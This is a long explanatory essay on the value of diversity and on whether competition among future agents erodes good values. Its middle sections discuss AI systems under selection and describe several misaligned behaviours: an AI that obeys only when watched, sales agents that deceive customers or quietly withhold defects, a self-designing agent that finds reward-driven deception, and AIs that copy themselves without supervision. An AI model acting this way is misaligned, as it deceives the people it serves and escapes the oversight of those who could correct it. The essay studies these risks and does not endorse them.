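That step is also the most contentious, because it includes moral opinions. Baum and Owe point out that people who are confident in their own moral views will think moral diversity leaves others pursuing worse ends. Schwitzgebel replies that ethics often has no single best answer. He adds that a farmer, an athlete and a civil rights lawyer will value different things, and that we can't neatly separate their moral values from the rest. This is a reason to welcome variety among reasonable answers, but not to want a few people who enjoy cruelty. Schwitzgebel himself hopes the disagreements on his planet stop short of genocide.

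### Cases against diversity

Many environmentalists treat the extinction of a single species as a serious loss. Elliott Sober argued in 1986 that the value of diversity can't explain this, because losing one species among many hardly reduces diversity. Environmentalists sometimes answer that ignoring one small loss after another will end in wholesale extinction. According to Karkathar's *The Value of Biodiversity*, Sober replied that we can't tell from this slippery-slope argument whether we are at the start of the slope or close to disaster.

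Neil Levy made the parallel argument about cultures in 2002. He imagined a machine that painlessly turns willing members of a minority culture, such as Inuit, into members of the majority culture, and may even leave them better off. Many people would regret the minority culture's disappearance. But if plenty of cultures remain, the lost diversity seems too small to explain the strength of their regret.

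Baum and Owe never claimed that diversity is the only thing people value, and they accept that these arguments may show it isn't. A species or a culture may have value of its own. Sober suggested comparing the value of nature with that of art, and Oxford University Press' *Chapter 37 Chapter Summary* notes that he kept our usual concern for the welfare of individuals. Disparity also provides part of the missing explanation, because losing the last member of an ancient lineage reduces diversity far more than losing one of a thousand similar beetles.

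Patrick Shin objects that it would be absurd to care whether a gang of violent bank robbers, or their hostages, were racially diverse. In his view, racial diversity matters only in certain settings, such as education, and value that depends on the setting is not intrinsic. Baum and Owe agree that intrinsic value can't depend on the setting, but if the capsule could carry only three bank robbers, they would prefer a racially diverse three, other things being equal. Caring about diversity in Shin's example may seem absurd only because the danger to the hostages matters so much more, which would make a small intrinsic value hard to notice.

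In other examples, diversity seems bad. Mathieu Bouville observed that a mostly healthy population would become more diverse if more people were sick, and that prisons would have a more even balance of men and women if courts locked up more women. Sahotra Sarkar argued that a wealthy population would need more poverty to become more diverse.

Baum and Owe reply that poverty is bad mainly because of its effects. If a poor family and a rich one were equally happy, it isn't obvious that they would make a worse society than two rich families. They also say that people who value diversity usually mean differences of type, whereas rich and poor people differ in how much wealth they have. On Stirling's definition, spreading amounts more evenly increases diversity.

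These replies work less well for sickness. Diseases come in types, so a town with forty different diseases has the kind of variety that people value in species. Stirling's definition doesn't help if the categories are "healthy" and "sick", because a town with both has more categories than a town with only one. A better reply is the one Baum and Owe give about prisons, that other values can outweigh diversity. Their tentative view that a variety of bad things is itself bad would also explain why nobody wants more kinds of disease.

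Katie McShane imagined a world with so many kinds of things, so different from one another, that nature had hardly any unity. Baum and Owe reply that too many species would stop an ecosystem from working properly, which is a practical harm. But someone could prefer a more unified world even if both worlds worked equally well. Baum and Owe would themselves give up 10 or 20 kinds of object for a better pattern, which suggests that they are also somewhat drawn to unity.

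### Suffering among wild animals

Welfarists believe that only the welfare of individuals has intrinsic value. For them, the variety of a forest matters only if it makes someone's life better or worse. Mosquera (2015) argues in *The harm they inflict when values conflict* that diversity is not an intrinsic good and that promoting it can cause a great deal of suffering and death, for example when conservationists kill members of invasive species or reintroduce predators. Killing grey squirrels might save red squirrels from the squirrelpox that the greys spread, but a welfarist would compare how much all the squirrels suffer with and without the cull, and would give no extra weight to keeping both species.

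Wild animals also suffer where nobody interferes. Suppose a pair of frogs produces 2,000 eggs in a lifetime. If the population is stable, an average of two offspring survive to replace their parents, and the other 1,998 die young, many from hunger, disease or predators. If each survivor's life is worth 100 and each early death counts as −1, the total for these offspring is 200 − 1,998 = −1,798. On these assumptions, a rainforest could be one of the most diverse places on Earth and still be bad overall.

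The numbers are invented, and the real balance is very uncertain. Nobody knows how much a tadpole feels, if anything, and eggs that die early probably feel nothing. Diversity also doesn't directly cause these deaths, because a stable pond with one species of frog would lose as many offspring as a pond with several species that breed at the same rate. The example shows only that a diverse world is not necessarily good for the animals in it.

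Defenders of biodiversity can answer that it has value beyond the welfare of animals. *Duties to Endangered Species* concedes that species have no preferences to satisfy or frustrate, but argues that if species have objective value, humans ought not to destroy it. *Toward a consensus on the intrinsic value of biodiversity* (Morrow, 2024) makes the more modest claim that biodiversity probably lacks the moral standing an individual can have, but may have intrinsic value in a weaker sense that doesn't require such standing.

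On this view, people can regret both the extinction of a frog species and the suffering of its tadpoles, but they still have to decide which matters more. If Baum and Owe are right that diversity is a weak value, a large amount of suffering would easily outweigh it. A defender of wild nature would then have to argue that most wild animals have good lives, or that species have much value beyond the diversity they add.

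### Varied goals and dull worlds

Baum and Owe's capsule and Schwitzgebel's planet test what humans would hope for, but other agents may not share those hopes. Yudkowsky argues in *Value is Fragile* that a future shaped by goals that do not inherit human morality in detail would contain almost nothing of worth.

Yudkowsky agrees that a galaxy full of strange beings enjoying their own incomprehensible pursuits would be wonderful, but he doesn't think arbitrary goals would produce one. He argues that most possible goals contain nothing like human boredom, the desire not to do the same thing over and over. An agent without boredom would still explore as long as exploring helped it reach its goal, but after that it would mostly repeat the best option it had found. If it had the resources for a billion attempts and tried 1,000 options once each, it would spend the remaining 99.9999% of its attempts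 on the best one.

Yudkowsky thinks other omissions could be just as disastrous. A mind might enjoy the feeling of discovery forever without discovering anything, or make real discoveries without any experience of them. Either omission, he argues, could make the future nearly worthless even if every other goal matched ours.

This seems to conflict with the small weight that Baum and Owe give to diversity. They treat diversity as a value to be added to others, while Yudkowsky treats novelty more like a factor in a multiplication. Suppose a cosmos scores 100 out of 100 for wellbeing and 0 for novelty. If we add the two scores and give novelty a small weight, the cosmos is nearly perfect, but if we multiply them, it is worthless.

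The strength of Yudkowsky's argument about boredom depends on the size of the repeated unit. The argument counts strongly against the genie tiling the cosmos with one blissful moment, because nothing new would ever happen to anyone. It counts much less against tiling the cosmos with copies of a planet that has ten thousand years of art, science and quarrels, because the inhabitants would have plenty of novelty, although the whole would still be repetitive.

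His claim about most possible goals is also weaker than it sounds. Nobody will pick an agent's goals at random from all possible ones, and agents that people raise or train may acquire some liking for novelty. Even an agent incapable of boredom could produce variety. If it valued each further object of a kind less than the last, as in Hurka's theory, it would make many kinds.

Even so, Yudkowsky's argument shows why varied agents need not produce a varied world. Suppose ten agents with different goals divide the universe equally, and each fills its share with copies of whatever it likes best. The effective number of kinds would be ten, or fewer if competition forced the agents to behave alike. A single agent that cared about variety could make millions of kinds. The same variety could come from a million agents who each copied one favourite object, but if none of those objects could feel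 anything, a welfarist would find no value in them, and Baum and Owe would probably find only a little.

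## Does competition between varied agents eliminate good values?

If agents with different goals gain resources at different rates, a world that starts with many value systems may not keep them. The value systems that spread fastest will take a growing share of resources, whether or not they are good. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) describes how this could gradually remove everything we care about while technology and wealth keep advancing. He argues that we have no good grounds for confidence that this won't happen, though he doesn't claim that it will.

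### Past progress is weak evidence

Bostrom has two objections to the view that evolution, whether of genes, culture or technology, will probably keep leading somewhere desirable. He calls this view Panglossian, after the optimist Pangloss in Voltaire's *Candide*. Some people infer it from the history of life on Earth, which began with unconscious cells and has produced creatures that reason, talk and write music.

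The first is that past progress may have been luck. Suppose life dies out on 99.9% of the planets where it starts, before anyone can wonder about its origins. The people on the remaining 0.1% would look back on an unbroken run of success, and so would people in a universe where life nearly always succeeds. So life's survival this far doesn't tell us what the odds were, though Bostrom allows that a close study of evolutionary history might. The argument covers only what has to happen for observers to exist. Observers don't have to be rich or happy, so it can't explain away two centuries of rising living standards, which Bostrom explains separately.

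His second objection is that even a nearly inevitable trend can end. Consciousness, play and friendship presumably helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, but they may not help future agents do the same.

### Two ways to lose what matters

Bostrom's first scenario begins with "uploading", which means scanning a human brain in fine detail and simulating it on a computer. Uploaded people can copy themselves. As neuroscience advances, they also learn to separate a mind into modules and connect modules from different minds. An upload that needs its accounts done can then buy time on a specialised arithmetic module instead of knowing arithmetic. Next it hires a module to put its thoughts into words, and eventually one to run its life. Uploads that prefer to do these things themselves may enjoy it, as some people enjoy knitting their own cardigans, but they earn less than their rivals and fall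 behind.

There may be nobody left who feels anything. We usually assume that a corporation has no feelings beyond those of the people in it, and in this scenario corporations have no people in them. The society might score very well on a measure of diversity, since it could contain many kinds of structure, some more intricate than anything that exists today, but Bostrom would still call it uninhabited. He doesn't object to machines replacing biological humans if the machines are conscious and their welfare matters.

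This scenario assumes that minds can be divided cleanly into separate modules. If a mathematics module works well only with a language module designed to fit it, and both need a matching module for making decisions, the most efficient unit might still be something like a whole mind. Bostrom accepts this possibility, but he points out that minds like ours may be the best design only for brains made of neurons, which can't copy their parts or send much information to other brains. The scenario also assumes that the efficient replacements would lack consciousness, and nobody knows whether they would.

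The second scenario needs neither assumption. Everyone stays conscious, but humour, love, games, art and friendship become rare or disappear because they no longer help agents compete. The most successful agents work without pause at dull, repetitive tasks that slightly raise some measure of economic output.

### Why the present may be unusual

Most people today don't feel much of this pressure. Bostrom attributes this to an "evolutionary disequilibrium", meaning that our inherited desires don't fit our current environment. A man who wanted as many children as possible would donate to sperm banks at every opportunity, but hardly any men do. Couples in rich countries often have far fewer children than they could support.

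If technology and society stayed as they are, Bostrom would expect selection to produce people who value having descendants for its own sake, or who instinctively dislike contraception. Culture could have the same effect sooner. He cites research from 1953 on the Hutterites, a religious community opposed to birth control, whose women had nine children on average.

Disequilibrium also explains the rise in living standards. Average income grows only when the economy grows faster than the population. The economist Thomas Malthus argued that higher wages would lead workers to raise more children, which would push wages back down. The last two hundred years seem to refute him, but Bostrom attributes the rise in incomes over that period to people's limited interest in having children and to how slowly humans reproduce.

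Uploads that wanted copies of themselves would face neither limit. A copy needs no childhood, so Bostrom thinks their population could double in days. Suppose it doubles every week while the economy doubles every year. After ten weeks there are 1,024 times as many uploads but only 14% more output, so average income has fallen to about 1/900 of what it was. In practice growth would stop earlier, once an average income could no longer pay for another copy. Settling space would postpone the problem only briefly, because unlimited copying is exponential and the speed of light limits how fast settlers can reach new resources.

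This reasoning seems sound if anyone may copy themselves without limit. But poverty removes only what costs money, so a poor upload could still enjoy its work if enjoyment didn't make it more expensive to run. The second scenario therefore also depends on the premise that enjoyment reduces output, which Bostrom suggests is possible but doesn't show.

People danced and joked even in the Pleistocene, when life was much harder, so play is not just a luxury of rich societies. One explanation is that such behaviour is a costly signal. Only a healthy peacock can maintain an enormous tail, so the tail is good evidence of health, and wit or grace might similarly be evidence of a good mind. If future agents also need to impress each other, some of what we value could survive.

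Bostrom is sceptical of this for three reasons. First, many displays in nature serve to attract mates, but uploads would reproduce by copying. Agents may also have easier ways to prove their qualities. Lenders already check bank statements rather than judging borrowers by their watches, and an auditor might be able to inspect an upload's mind directly. Finally, many extravagant displays aren't worth having. The Kwakiutl of the American Northwest, for example, publicly destroyed large amounts of wealth when their chiefs competed for status. These are good reasons not to rely on display, though they don't show that it would fail.

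### How quickly a small advantage spreads

A simple calculation shows how fast selection can work. Let r be the ratio of a variant's numbers to everyone else's. If the variant multiplies 1% faster in each generation, then after t generations

r = r₀ × 1.01ᵗ

where r₀ is the starting ratio. A variant that starts at one in a million draws level with everyone else when 1.01ᵗ reaches a million, so t = ln(1,000,000) / ln(1.01), or about 1,390 generations. At 25 years per generation, this takes about 35,000 years. At one day per generation, it takes less than four.

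The last column of the table shows what happens if the advantage vanishes once the variant makes up 30% of the population.

| Generation | Time at 25 years each | Time at one day each | Variant's share, constant advantage | Variant's share, advantage ends at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.0001% | 0.0001% |
| 500 | 12,500 years | 1.4 years | 0.014% | 0.014% |
| 1,000 | 25,000 years | 2.7 years | 2.1% | 2.1% |
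| 1,390 | 34,750 years | 3.8 years | 50% | 30% |
| 1,850 | 46,250 years | 5.1 years | 99% | 30% |

With a constant advantage, the variant spends its first 1,000 generations as a tiny minority that would be easy to ignore, and then takes over almost completely in the next 850. Making it rarer at the start doesn't help much. If it began at one in a billion, it would need only 694 more generations, which is less than two years at one day each. (Luck matters more for a single new copy. With an advantage of only 1%, its line has roughly a 98% chance of dying out early.)

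Agents that foresee losing to competitors may change their behavior before their numbers fall. Bostrom notes that a group that expects to lose to harder-working rivals might give up its leisure immediately. Competition could then remove leisure in a single generation, without any selection.

If the variant's advantage ends when it reaches 30% of the population, it never takes over. The original type keeps the other 70%, although it never had an advantage of its own. This is a simple kind of frequency-dependent selection. For example, a trader who exploits careless customers does worse as other traders do the same and customers become more careful.

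But this protection depends on there being only one such variant. If three variants each had a 1% advantage that disappeared when they reached 30% of the population, they would together reach 90% and leave the original type with 10%. If there were four, each would approach 25% and keep its advantage, and the original type would dwindle towards nothing. Selection would then have increased the population's diversity, from one common type to four, while eliminating the original type. To be safe, a good value system must itself gain an advantage when it becomes rare.

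Agents with good values can become a smaller part of the population without dying out. Bostrom distinguishes two cases. These agents might lose their resources, or they might keep their numbers while everyone else grows. He considers the second a disaster too, because the others would use up resources that could have supported good lives. But he accepts that agents without such lives can be useful. If robots that feel nothing raised the world's resources from 100 units to 5,000, people who went from owning everything to owning a tenth would have 500 units, five times as much as before.

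### Would selection make AI systems selfish?

In 2023 the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that natural selection will favour selfish AI systems. *The Selfish Machine?* (Boudry and Friederich, 2025) summarises his argument before disputing it. On this argument, AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions for natural selection because they differ from one another, developers base new systems on earlier ones, and some systems spread more than others. Selection usually makes creatures selfish, because altruism evolves mainly towards relatives or partners who can return a favour. Hendrycks thinks neither condition for altruism is likely to hold for AI systems much more capable than humans, so the systems that survive would be the ones that put their own spread first.

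Competition could eliminate good values even if nobody wants it to. A company might test two AI sales agents, one that always tells customers about a product's defects and one that does so only when they would probably find out anyway. If the second sells more, the company will probably buy more copies of it, even if no one there intends to deceive anyone.

Boudry and Friederich reply that Lewontin's conditions are too weak to support the conclusion. Dogs also vary, inherit traits and reproduce at different rates, but breeders have made many of them docile, partly by killing or not breeding from those that attacked people. Selection produces whatever traits the selector wants, and here the selectors are human. Boudry and Friederich call a population domesticated if humans control its reproduction and feral if it has escaped that control. By this test, house cats are only partly domesticated,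 since most choose their own mates. AI systems were clearly domesticated when Boudry and Friederich wrote. They point out that GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by making slightly different copies of itself and competing with other models.

They also describe ways AI development differs from typical natural selection. Developers borrow ideas from rivals, so lines of descent mix, and they make large, planned changes instead of many small accidental ones. These differences make selection less useful for explaining how AI systems turn out, but they matter less than who controls reproduction in determining whether the systems become selfish.

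Boudry and Friederich stress that domestication doesn't guarantee safety. Some breeders want fighting dogs, and an army might want AI systems that kill efficiently. Boudry and Friederich also agree with Hendrycks that AI systems that copied themselves without supervision and competed for resources would be a grave danger.

An AI system that understands how people select it might hide its selfishness. Boudry and Friederich reply that this argument is close to circular, since the system would have to be selfish already. That is a fair reply to the claim that selection creates selfishness from nothing, but selection can spread selfishness if even a few systems already have it, whatever its origin. Suppose that of 1,000 systems, 900 are obedient, 90 are openly disobedient and 10 obey only when someone is watching. Removing the 90 raises the share of the 10 from 1% to 1.1%. If those 10 also perform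 a little better than honest systems, selection will favour them until someone learns to detect them.

Breeders also compete with each other. Bostrom argues that a power that controls evolution inside its own borders will still face selection from outside, because rivals that care only about winning will outgrow it. Suppose ten companies of equal size sell AI systems, and each controls which agents it breeds. Nine reject the deceptive sales agent and the tenth keeps it. If the tenth grows 1% faster each month, it will match the other nine combined after about 18 years.

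Boudry and Friederich compare AI with nuclear energy and aviation, and argue that ruthless market competition need not produce selfish systems. Markets do punish some failures, as when an airline loses passengers after its planes crash, and regulators can ground its fleet. But a company whose AI quietly withholds information may never face such penalties, so the comparison is most reassuring for failures that people can see.

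### Breeders and ecosystems

In *Evolvable AI* (2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which humans decide which systems reproduce, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment without human direction. They think AI systems capable of Darwinian evolution may emerge soon. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's announcement of the paper, such systems could evolve quickly because they could pass on traits acquired during use and improve by design, without waiting for lucky mutations.

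In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), Boudry welcomes the distinction, which is much like his own, but thinks we are further from an ecosystem scenario than the paper suggests. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry appeal to the precautionary principle that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. The principle may justify acting early, but it isn't evidence about how near the danger is.

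That question is hard to settle without measurements. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, ask for a reproducible way to tell when a system can evolve enough to need controls. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) suggests tracking risks from each system to its successors, and tracking how unsafe behaviour spreads when many systems adapt to each other. It also warns against relying on incident counts. If the number of AI systems grows tenfold and incidents double, the average system has become safer, but people face more danger in total.

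Boudry and Friederich are right that selection with foresight is not blind, but foresight helps only when it is aimed at the right goal, and can otherwise make matters worse. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) uses a mathematical model to compare Darwinian evolution, Lamarckian evolution (in which offspring inherit what their parents acquired) and evolution that agents direct themselves. It warns that more capable systems may be quicker to find the behaviour that a mistaken goal rewards, without correcting the mistake. For example, if a company judges its sales agents only by revenue, an agent that designs its own successor may arrive in one step at deception that would have taken years to emerge by trial and error.

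### Does harsh competition produce cooperation?

In a talk at the Post-AGI Workshop in San Diego in December 2025, the AI researcher Beren Millidge challenged the idea that intense competition eliminates everything except the drive to spread. His first example was plankton, which compete fiercely in an ocean that is much the same everywhere, without any single type replacing all the others. An organism that uses energy on one ability has less for the rest, so species specialise in different abilities. Each species also creates opportunities for others, such as those that eat it. And when a species becomes very common, its rivals benefit more from evolving ways to beat it, which reduces its advantage.

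Millidge also argued that human values came from competition. A group that cooperates can usually defeat individuals who don't, so selection favoured affection, which holds groups together, and anger, which leads people to punish cheats. Many animals have similar drives. In his view, ideals such as honour, justice and charity are ways societies encourage cooperation, so a society of competing AI systems might develop similar ideals.

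He doesn't expect this to happen everywhere, and he listed six conditions under which cooperative values develop.

| Condition | Why it supports cooperation | How AI might change it |
|---|---|---|
| Roughly equal power | No one can ignore a coalition of the others | One agent might become stronger than all the rest together |
| Shared gains | Both sides benefit from trade and joint work | Agents with single, opposed goals have less to trade |
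| A need to prevent cheating | Many human values exist to discourage it | If AI systems can read each other's minds, these values may become unnecessary |
| Repeated dealings, memory and reputation | Cheats lose future partners | Longer lives and better memories would probably help |
| Good communication | Agents can make agreements | AI systems might share thoughts directly, which would help |
| Limited computation | Agents follow simple rules such as "do not steal" | A very capable agent could work out each time whether stealing pays |

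An example shows how repeated dealings and equal power work together. Two agents each earn 3 per round if they cooperate and 1 if both cheat. An agent that cheats a cooperative partner earns 5 in that round, but the partner never cooperates with it again. If there is always a probability w of another round, cooperating is at least as profitable as cheating when

3 / (1 − w) ≥ 5 + w / (1 − w)

The left side is the expected total from cooperating every time. The right side is the expected total from getting 5 now and 1 in every later round. Cooperating does at least as well if w is at least 0.5.

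Now suppose one agent can seize everything its partner owns and then get 4 per round alone. Cooperating still gets it only 3, so seizing is better for it at every value of w. Good memories and long lives therefore don't protect a partner whose resources are worth more to the stronger agent than its help.

Several commenters on Millidge's talk raised objections of this kind. One wrote that AI systems might well develop their own forms of trust, reputation and affection, but that nothing guarantees they would extend these to humans or to machines that can feel. Corporations also have reputations and keep agreements, yet a world that contained only corporations would be dead. Another pointed to how humans treat other animals, most of which are too weak to bargain.

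A third commenter distinguished caring about a friend for the friend's own sake from being friendly because it is useful. Humans evolved to have at least some of the first kind of friendliness. An agent that can plan doesn't need it, since it can work out when being friendly is useful, and it will betray its friends when that changes. If we value real friendship, we might find very little of it in a society of shrewd and reliable business partners.

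Someone defending the talk accepted much of this, agreeing that competition doesn't always produce goodness and that cooperation need not include humans. The remaining claim is that competition can produce good values and did so at least once, which is enough to refute the view that it always destroys them. But we are a product of that competition, so our own case is weak evidence of how likely competition is to produce good values, just as the survival of life on Earth is weak evidence in Bostrom's first objection.

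The plankton are evidence that a variety of strategies can survive competition, but not that any particular value will. The example with four variants shows that variety can persist even when a particular value is lost.

Millidge also suggested that agents might merge. Empires stay limited in size partly because rulers have to rely on generals and officials with their own ambitions. An AI system could send exact copies of itself instead, so very large "super-minds" might form, much as single cells once joined to form animals. He thought humans might take part through devices that connect brains to computers. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025) also discusses whether humans and AI could become a single "evolutionary individual". But being part of a larger organism isn't necessarily good for the parts. Animals shed and replace their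 own cells all the time, and the cells gain only the survival of their genes.

### Could exact copying stop values from evolving?

Competition can shape values only while different values lead to different results. In his July 2025 talk *Can goodness compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith explained that they might not, because one party can supply the values while another does the work, as when parents hire a security guard to protect their children. He thinks human labour will almost certainly be uncompetitive once technology is advanced enough, but AI systems could do the work while human values direct it. An agent could even reinvest everything while competition lasted and enjoy the proceeds afterwards, in which case its good values would not put it at a disadvantage. This is the idea behind the strategy-stealing assumption.

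This requires values to survive until the competition ends. Bostrom thinks advanced agents could practically eliminate copying errors. They could check several times that a copy is identical before running it, and encrypt a machine's instructions so that any random change would almost certainly break it.

But exact copying doesn't stop selection. In Godfrey-Smith's example, every individual of type A split into perfect copies of itself, and A still took over from B because it divided sooner. Exact copying prevents new variants but preserves the advantages of old ones. If a few agents in the first generation care only about spreading, perfect copying will help them spread. Bostrom expects there would be some such agents, because at least a few people alive today would upload themselves, make many copies and give up leisure to get ahead.

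Copies that start out identical can also change later. Agents learn, meet new ideas, gain new abilities and connect with other minds, and Bostrom doubts that anyone could predict all the results. A society could prevent such changes by banning experiment and improvement, but he thinks such a fossilised world would be undesirable in itself. A less drastic option is what he calls a safety pact. Before changing itself, an agent gives a trusted friend, or a copy of itself, the power to reverse the change if the agent would have disapproved of it beforehand.

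Such precautions take time and resources, so agents that skip them have an advantage. Carlsmith lists this among the ways good values might lose, since an agent that doesn't care what its successors want doesn't need to check them. Suppose checking slows careful agents by 1% per generation. Careless agents then have the advantage shown in the table, and can grow from one in a million to half the population in about 1,390 generations.

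The careless agents' original values wouldn't necessarily spread with them. If 0.1% of careless copies acquire new values in each generation, only about a quarter of the careless agents will still have the original values by the time they are as numerous as the careful ones. If 2% do, practically none will. This assumes that the changed agents stay careless and multiply as fast as the others. At the 2% rate, careless agents with the original values multiply more slowly than careful agents, since 1.01 × 0.98 is less than 1. An agent that cares about its own goals would therefore be right to spend resources on checking, but it could still end up in a world full of agents that didn't check.

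Distance makes checking harder. Millidge points out that a mind based near the Sun would wait years for a reply from Alpha Centauri, so it would have to send a successor it trusted to act alone. The more slowly such successors' values drifted, the farther a single set of values could spread. He compares a part of a super-mind that begins to reproduce for its own benefit to cancer, which animals still get despite having evolved many defences against it.

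So it seems competition could stop shaping values, but exact copying isn't enough. Agents would also need to start with values that spread equally well, or keep their values stable using few resources until the competition ended, or live under an authority that held back the fastest growers. Bostrom proposes the last of these, a singleton that changes which traits succeed.

### What a fully competitive world might contain

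If competition continued without limit, the winners might be agents that value growth and the consumption of resources for their own sake. Carlsmith calls such values "locust-like", though in the questions after his talk he said he regretted the word because it implies a pest, and suggested "power maximizer" instead. Even a weak tendency to value power for its own sake could bring some advantage, so he expects competition to push agents in that direction well before a complete power maximizer exists.

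Carlsmith thinks such agents may have more value than grey goo, though people usually imagine them as equally worthless. Agents that settle galaxies have to build spaceships, solve unfamiliar problems and outwit rivals, so a competitive world would probably contain a great deal of intelligence and knowledge. An audience member objected that a mindless blight might use resources more efficiently. Carlsmith agreed that such a blight could succeed for a while, but thought it would probably need intelligence to deal with capable opponents.

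Whether anything else survives depends on how closely it is tied to power. Carlsmith goes through several candidates:

- Consciousness might come with any mind that can model itself and the world. If so, a competitive world would have plenty of it, but nobody understands consciousness well enough to say.
- Pleasure might come from getting what one wants, and competitive agents would still want things. He finds this less convincing.
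- Beauty might be a by-product of good design, as it seems to be in a gazelle. But missiles aren't very beautiful, and factories are only "okay".
- Cooperation might continue between agents that are useful to each other, but probably without kindness to the weak.

He worries generally that when two things usually occur together, strong enough selection for one produces it without the other. Dog breeding is a small-scale example. A dog with a moderately short nose can still breathe well, but breeders who selected hard for flat faces produced dogs that struggle to breathe. If power and joy are different things, agents selected only for power may have little joy.

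Markets don't clearly solve this problem. When another questioner suggested that market competition rewards whoever gives people what they want, Carlsmith replied that markets respond to those who can pay. Two unconscious agents, one that wants paper clips and one that wants staples, could trade very profitably in a perfectly working market without benefiting anyone who can feel.

A competitive world might at least be varied. Carlsmith notes that there may be no single best competitor, because A can beat B, B can beat C and C can beat A. The winner can also depend on the environment, as a shark beats a gorilla in water but loses to it on land. The result could be more like an ecosystem, in which strategies keep changing as others adapt to them, than a universe of identical paper clips. Someone like Schwitzgebel would find this more consoling than a welfarist would.

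Carlsmith suggests that people may see such a world much as they see nature, which some admire and others find appalling. The comparison is only partly comforting, since so many wild animals die young. He thinks a fully competitive future might turn out all right, but he finds a terrible outcome plausible enough that he wouldn't take the chance. Even if its inhabitants were conscious and clever, they would probably still fight wars. Agents that value growth for its own sake would also have little reason to agree to slow down.

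## Would powerful agents with different values fight or bargain?

A value system can lose its share of the future because its rivals grow faster, or because somebody kills the people who hold it. Some writers think differences between settlements will make catastrophic war very hard to avoid once humanity spreads into space. Others think distance will prevent war, and agents who can badly damage each other usually have a reason to make a deal.

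### From settlement to war

Torres (2018), in *Why we should think twice about colonizing space*, gave the pessimistic argument in an essay for Nautilus, a science magazine. It summarises a longer paper in the journal *Futures* and assumes that there are no technologically advanced aliens. The steps are:

1. Settlers diverge. Natural selection adapts them to different planets and spacecraft, and they change their own bodies and brains with technology, which probably matters more. They also develop their own languages, religions and governments.
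2. They stop understanding each other. Some may doubt that the others are conscious, and so see nothing wrong in harming them.
3. They stop trusting each other. Each arms itself in case of attack, and each takes the other's weapons as a sign that an attack is coming. Scholars of international relations call this the security dilemma, and it can arise even if everyone wants peace.
4. Nobody can police them. A signal takes 20.4 years to reach the star Gliese 581, and a ship travelling at a quarter of the speed of light takes about 80.
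5. Threats of retaliation don't work either. With perhaps billions of species, a victim may not know who attacked it, and defences have often lagged behind new weapons.
6. Someone strikes first, perhaps only because it fears a later attack.

The philosopher Danaher (2018), in *Thomas Hobbes in Space*, explains how the argument draws on Thomas Hobbes, who gave three motives for violence: competition for scarce resources, fear for one's own safety, and the desire for a fearsome reputation. Hobbes thought that only a powerful state, which he called Leviathan, could stop the resulting "war of all against all". Some scholars reply that countries on Earth often keep the peace without a world government, because democracies rarely fight each other and trading partners would lose a lot from war. Torres answers that space settlements may not be democratic or trade with each other.

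Danaher points out that the conclusion could mean either that settlers can't rule out a catastrophic war or that such a war is likely. The six steps support the first claim much better than the second. But nobody can rule out a catastrophic war on Earth either, so the first claim alone is a poor reason to stay here. Torres nevertheless concludes in the longer paper that every second of delay in settling space is "immensely desirable".

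The political scientist Daniel Deudney, whose work inspired the essay, makes a related case in *Dark Skies* (2020). The book argues that colonies in space would create severe threats of their own, and that long-range missiles, which travel through space, have already made nuclear war more likely. Gottlieb (2023), in *Should we colonize (interstellar) space?*, summarises six dangers that Deudney expects from expansion:

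- more opportunities for increasingly violent war
- the use of natural hazards, such as asteroids, as weapons
- weaker restraints on dangerous technologies
- totalitarian rule
- settlers who become alien to each other in body and culture
- new technologies with dangers that nobody has foreseen

Most of these dangers could arise without anyone leaving the solar system. For example, engineers who can deflect asteroids away from Earth can also direct one at it. A Space Review article defending space settlement notes that Deudney rates wars between worlds and species as "catastrophic", and argues that settlement could reduce some threats to humanity's existence to catastrophes that humanity survives.

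### Would the motives survive?

Ćirković (2018) replied to the longer paper in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, arguing that Hobbes was describing biological humans, whose aggression, territoriality and favouritism towards relatives come from natural selection. The descendants that Torres imagines have moved beyond biological evolution, so we shouldn't assume that they keep these drives. His example is the uploaded minds in Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora*, who can copy themselves easily and have no genes to pass on. Ćirković accepts that clashing goals and ideologies can also cause conflict, but says that anyone who thinks these are the main cause of war has to show it.

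This is a good reply to the claim that future agents will be naturally warlike, but the security dilemma doesn't depend on that claim. An agent with no anger and no interest in territory may still want to survive, which is enough reason to arm itself against a neighbour whose intentions it can't be sure of. Selection also continues without genes, as Bostrom's self-copying uploads illustrate.

Ćirković relies on this kind of selection himself in another reply. Bostrom's "orthogonality thesis" is that almost any goal can be combined with almost any level of intelligence. Ćirković thinks Torres wrongly infers from it that a settled universe would contain all sorts of goals in equal measure. He argues that if two agents started with equal resources, one that wanted as many spaceships as possible would quickly defeat one that wanted as many paper clips, and would leave more descendants.

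He is right that possible goals needn't be equally common, so the range of values in a settled galaxy may be much narrower than the range of conceivable ones. But this fits badly with his expectation of peace, because if the surviving goals belong to agents that build fleets and win conflicts, selection has reduced variety without making the population safer.

### Weapons and plunder

The longer paper also mentions weapons that could destroy entire galaxies. Ćirković calculates that separating all the stars of the Milky Way from one another would take about 6 × 10⁵⁰ joules, as much as would be released by converting more than 3,000 Suns completely into energy. He knows of no process that could supply this much energy. Even if one existed, the destruction would take tens or hundreds of millions of years, which would give the enemy plenty of time to prepare.

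However, an attacker could kill the people living around the stars without scattering the stars themselves. A one-tonne object travelling at a quarter of the speed of light has the energy of about 700 megatons of TNT, roughly 14 times the yield of the largest nuclear bomb ever tested. So any civilisation that can send heavy ships between stars within a human lifetime can probably do terrible damage to a planet.

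A more exotic possibility is that a powerful enough particle accelerator might start a bubble of destruction that spreads at the speed of light, if empty space is not in its most stable state. Ćirković calls this pure speculation. He adds that physicists have accepted experiments that are less risky than an extinction-level asteroid impact, traditionally put at about one in 100 million per year. That test is sensible for accidents but less useful for deliberate attacks, because an attacker would look for a way to cause the disaster.

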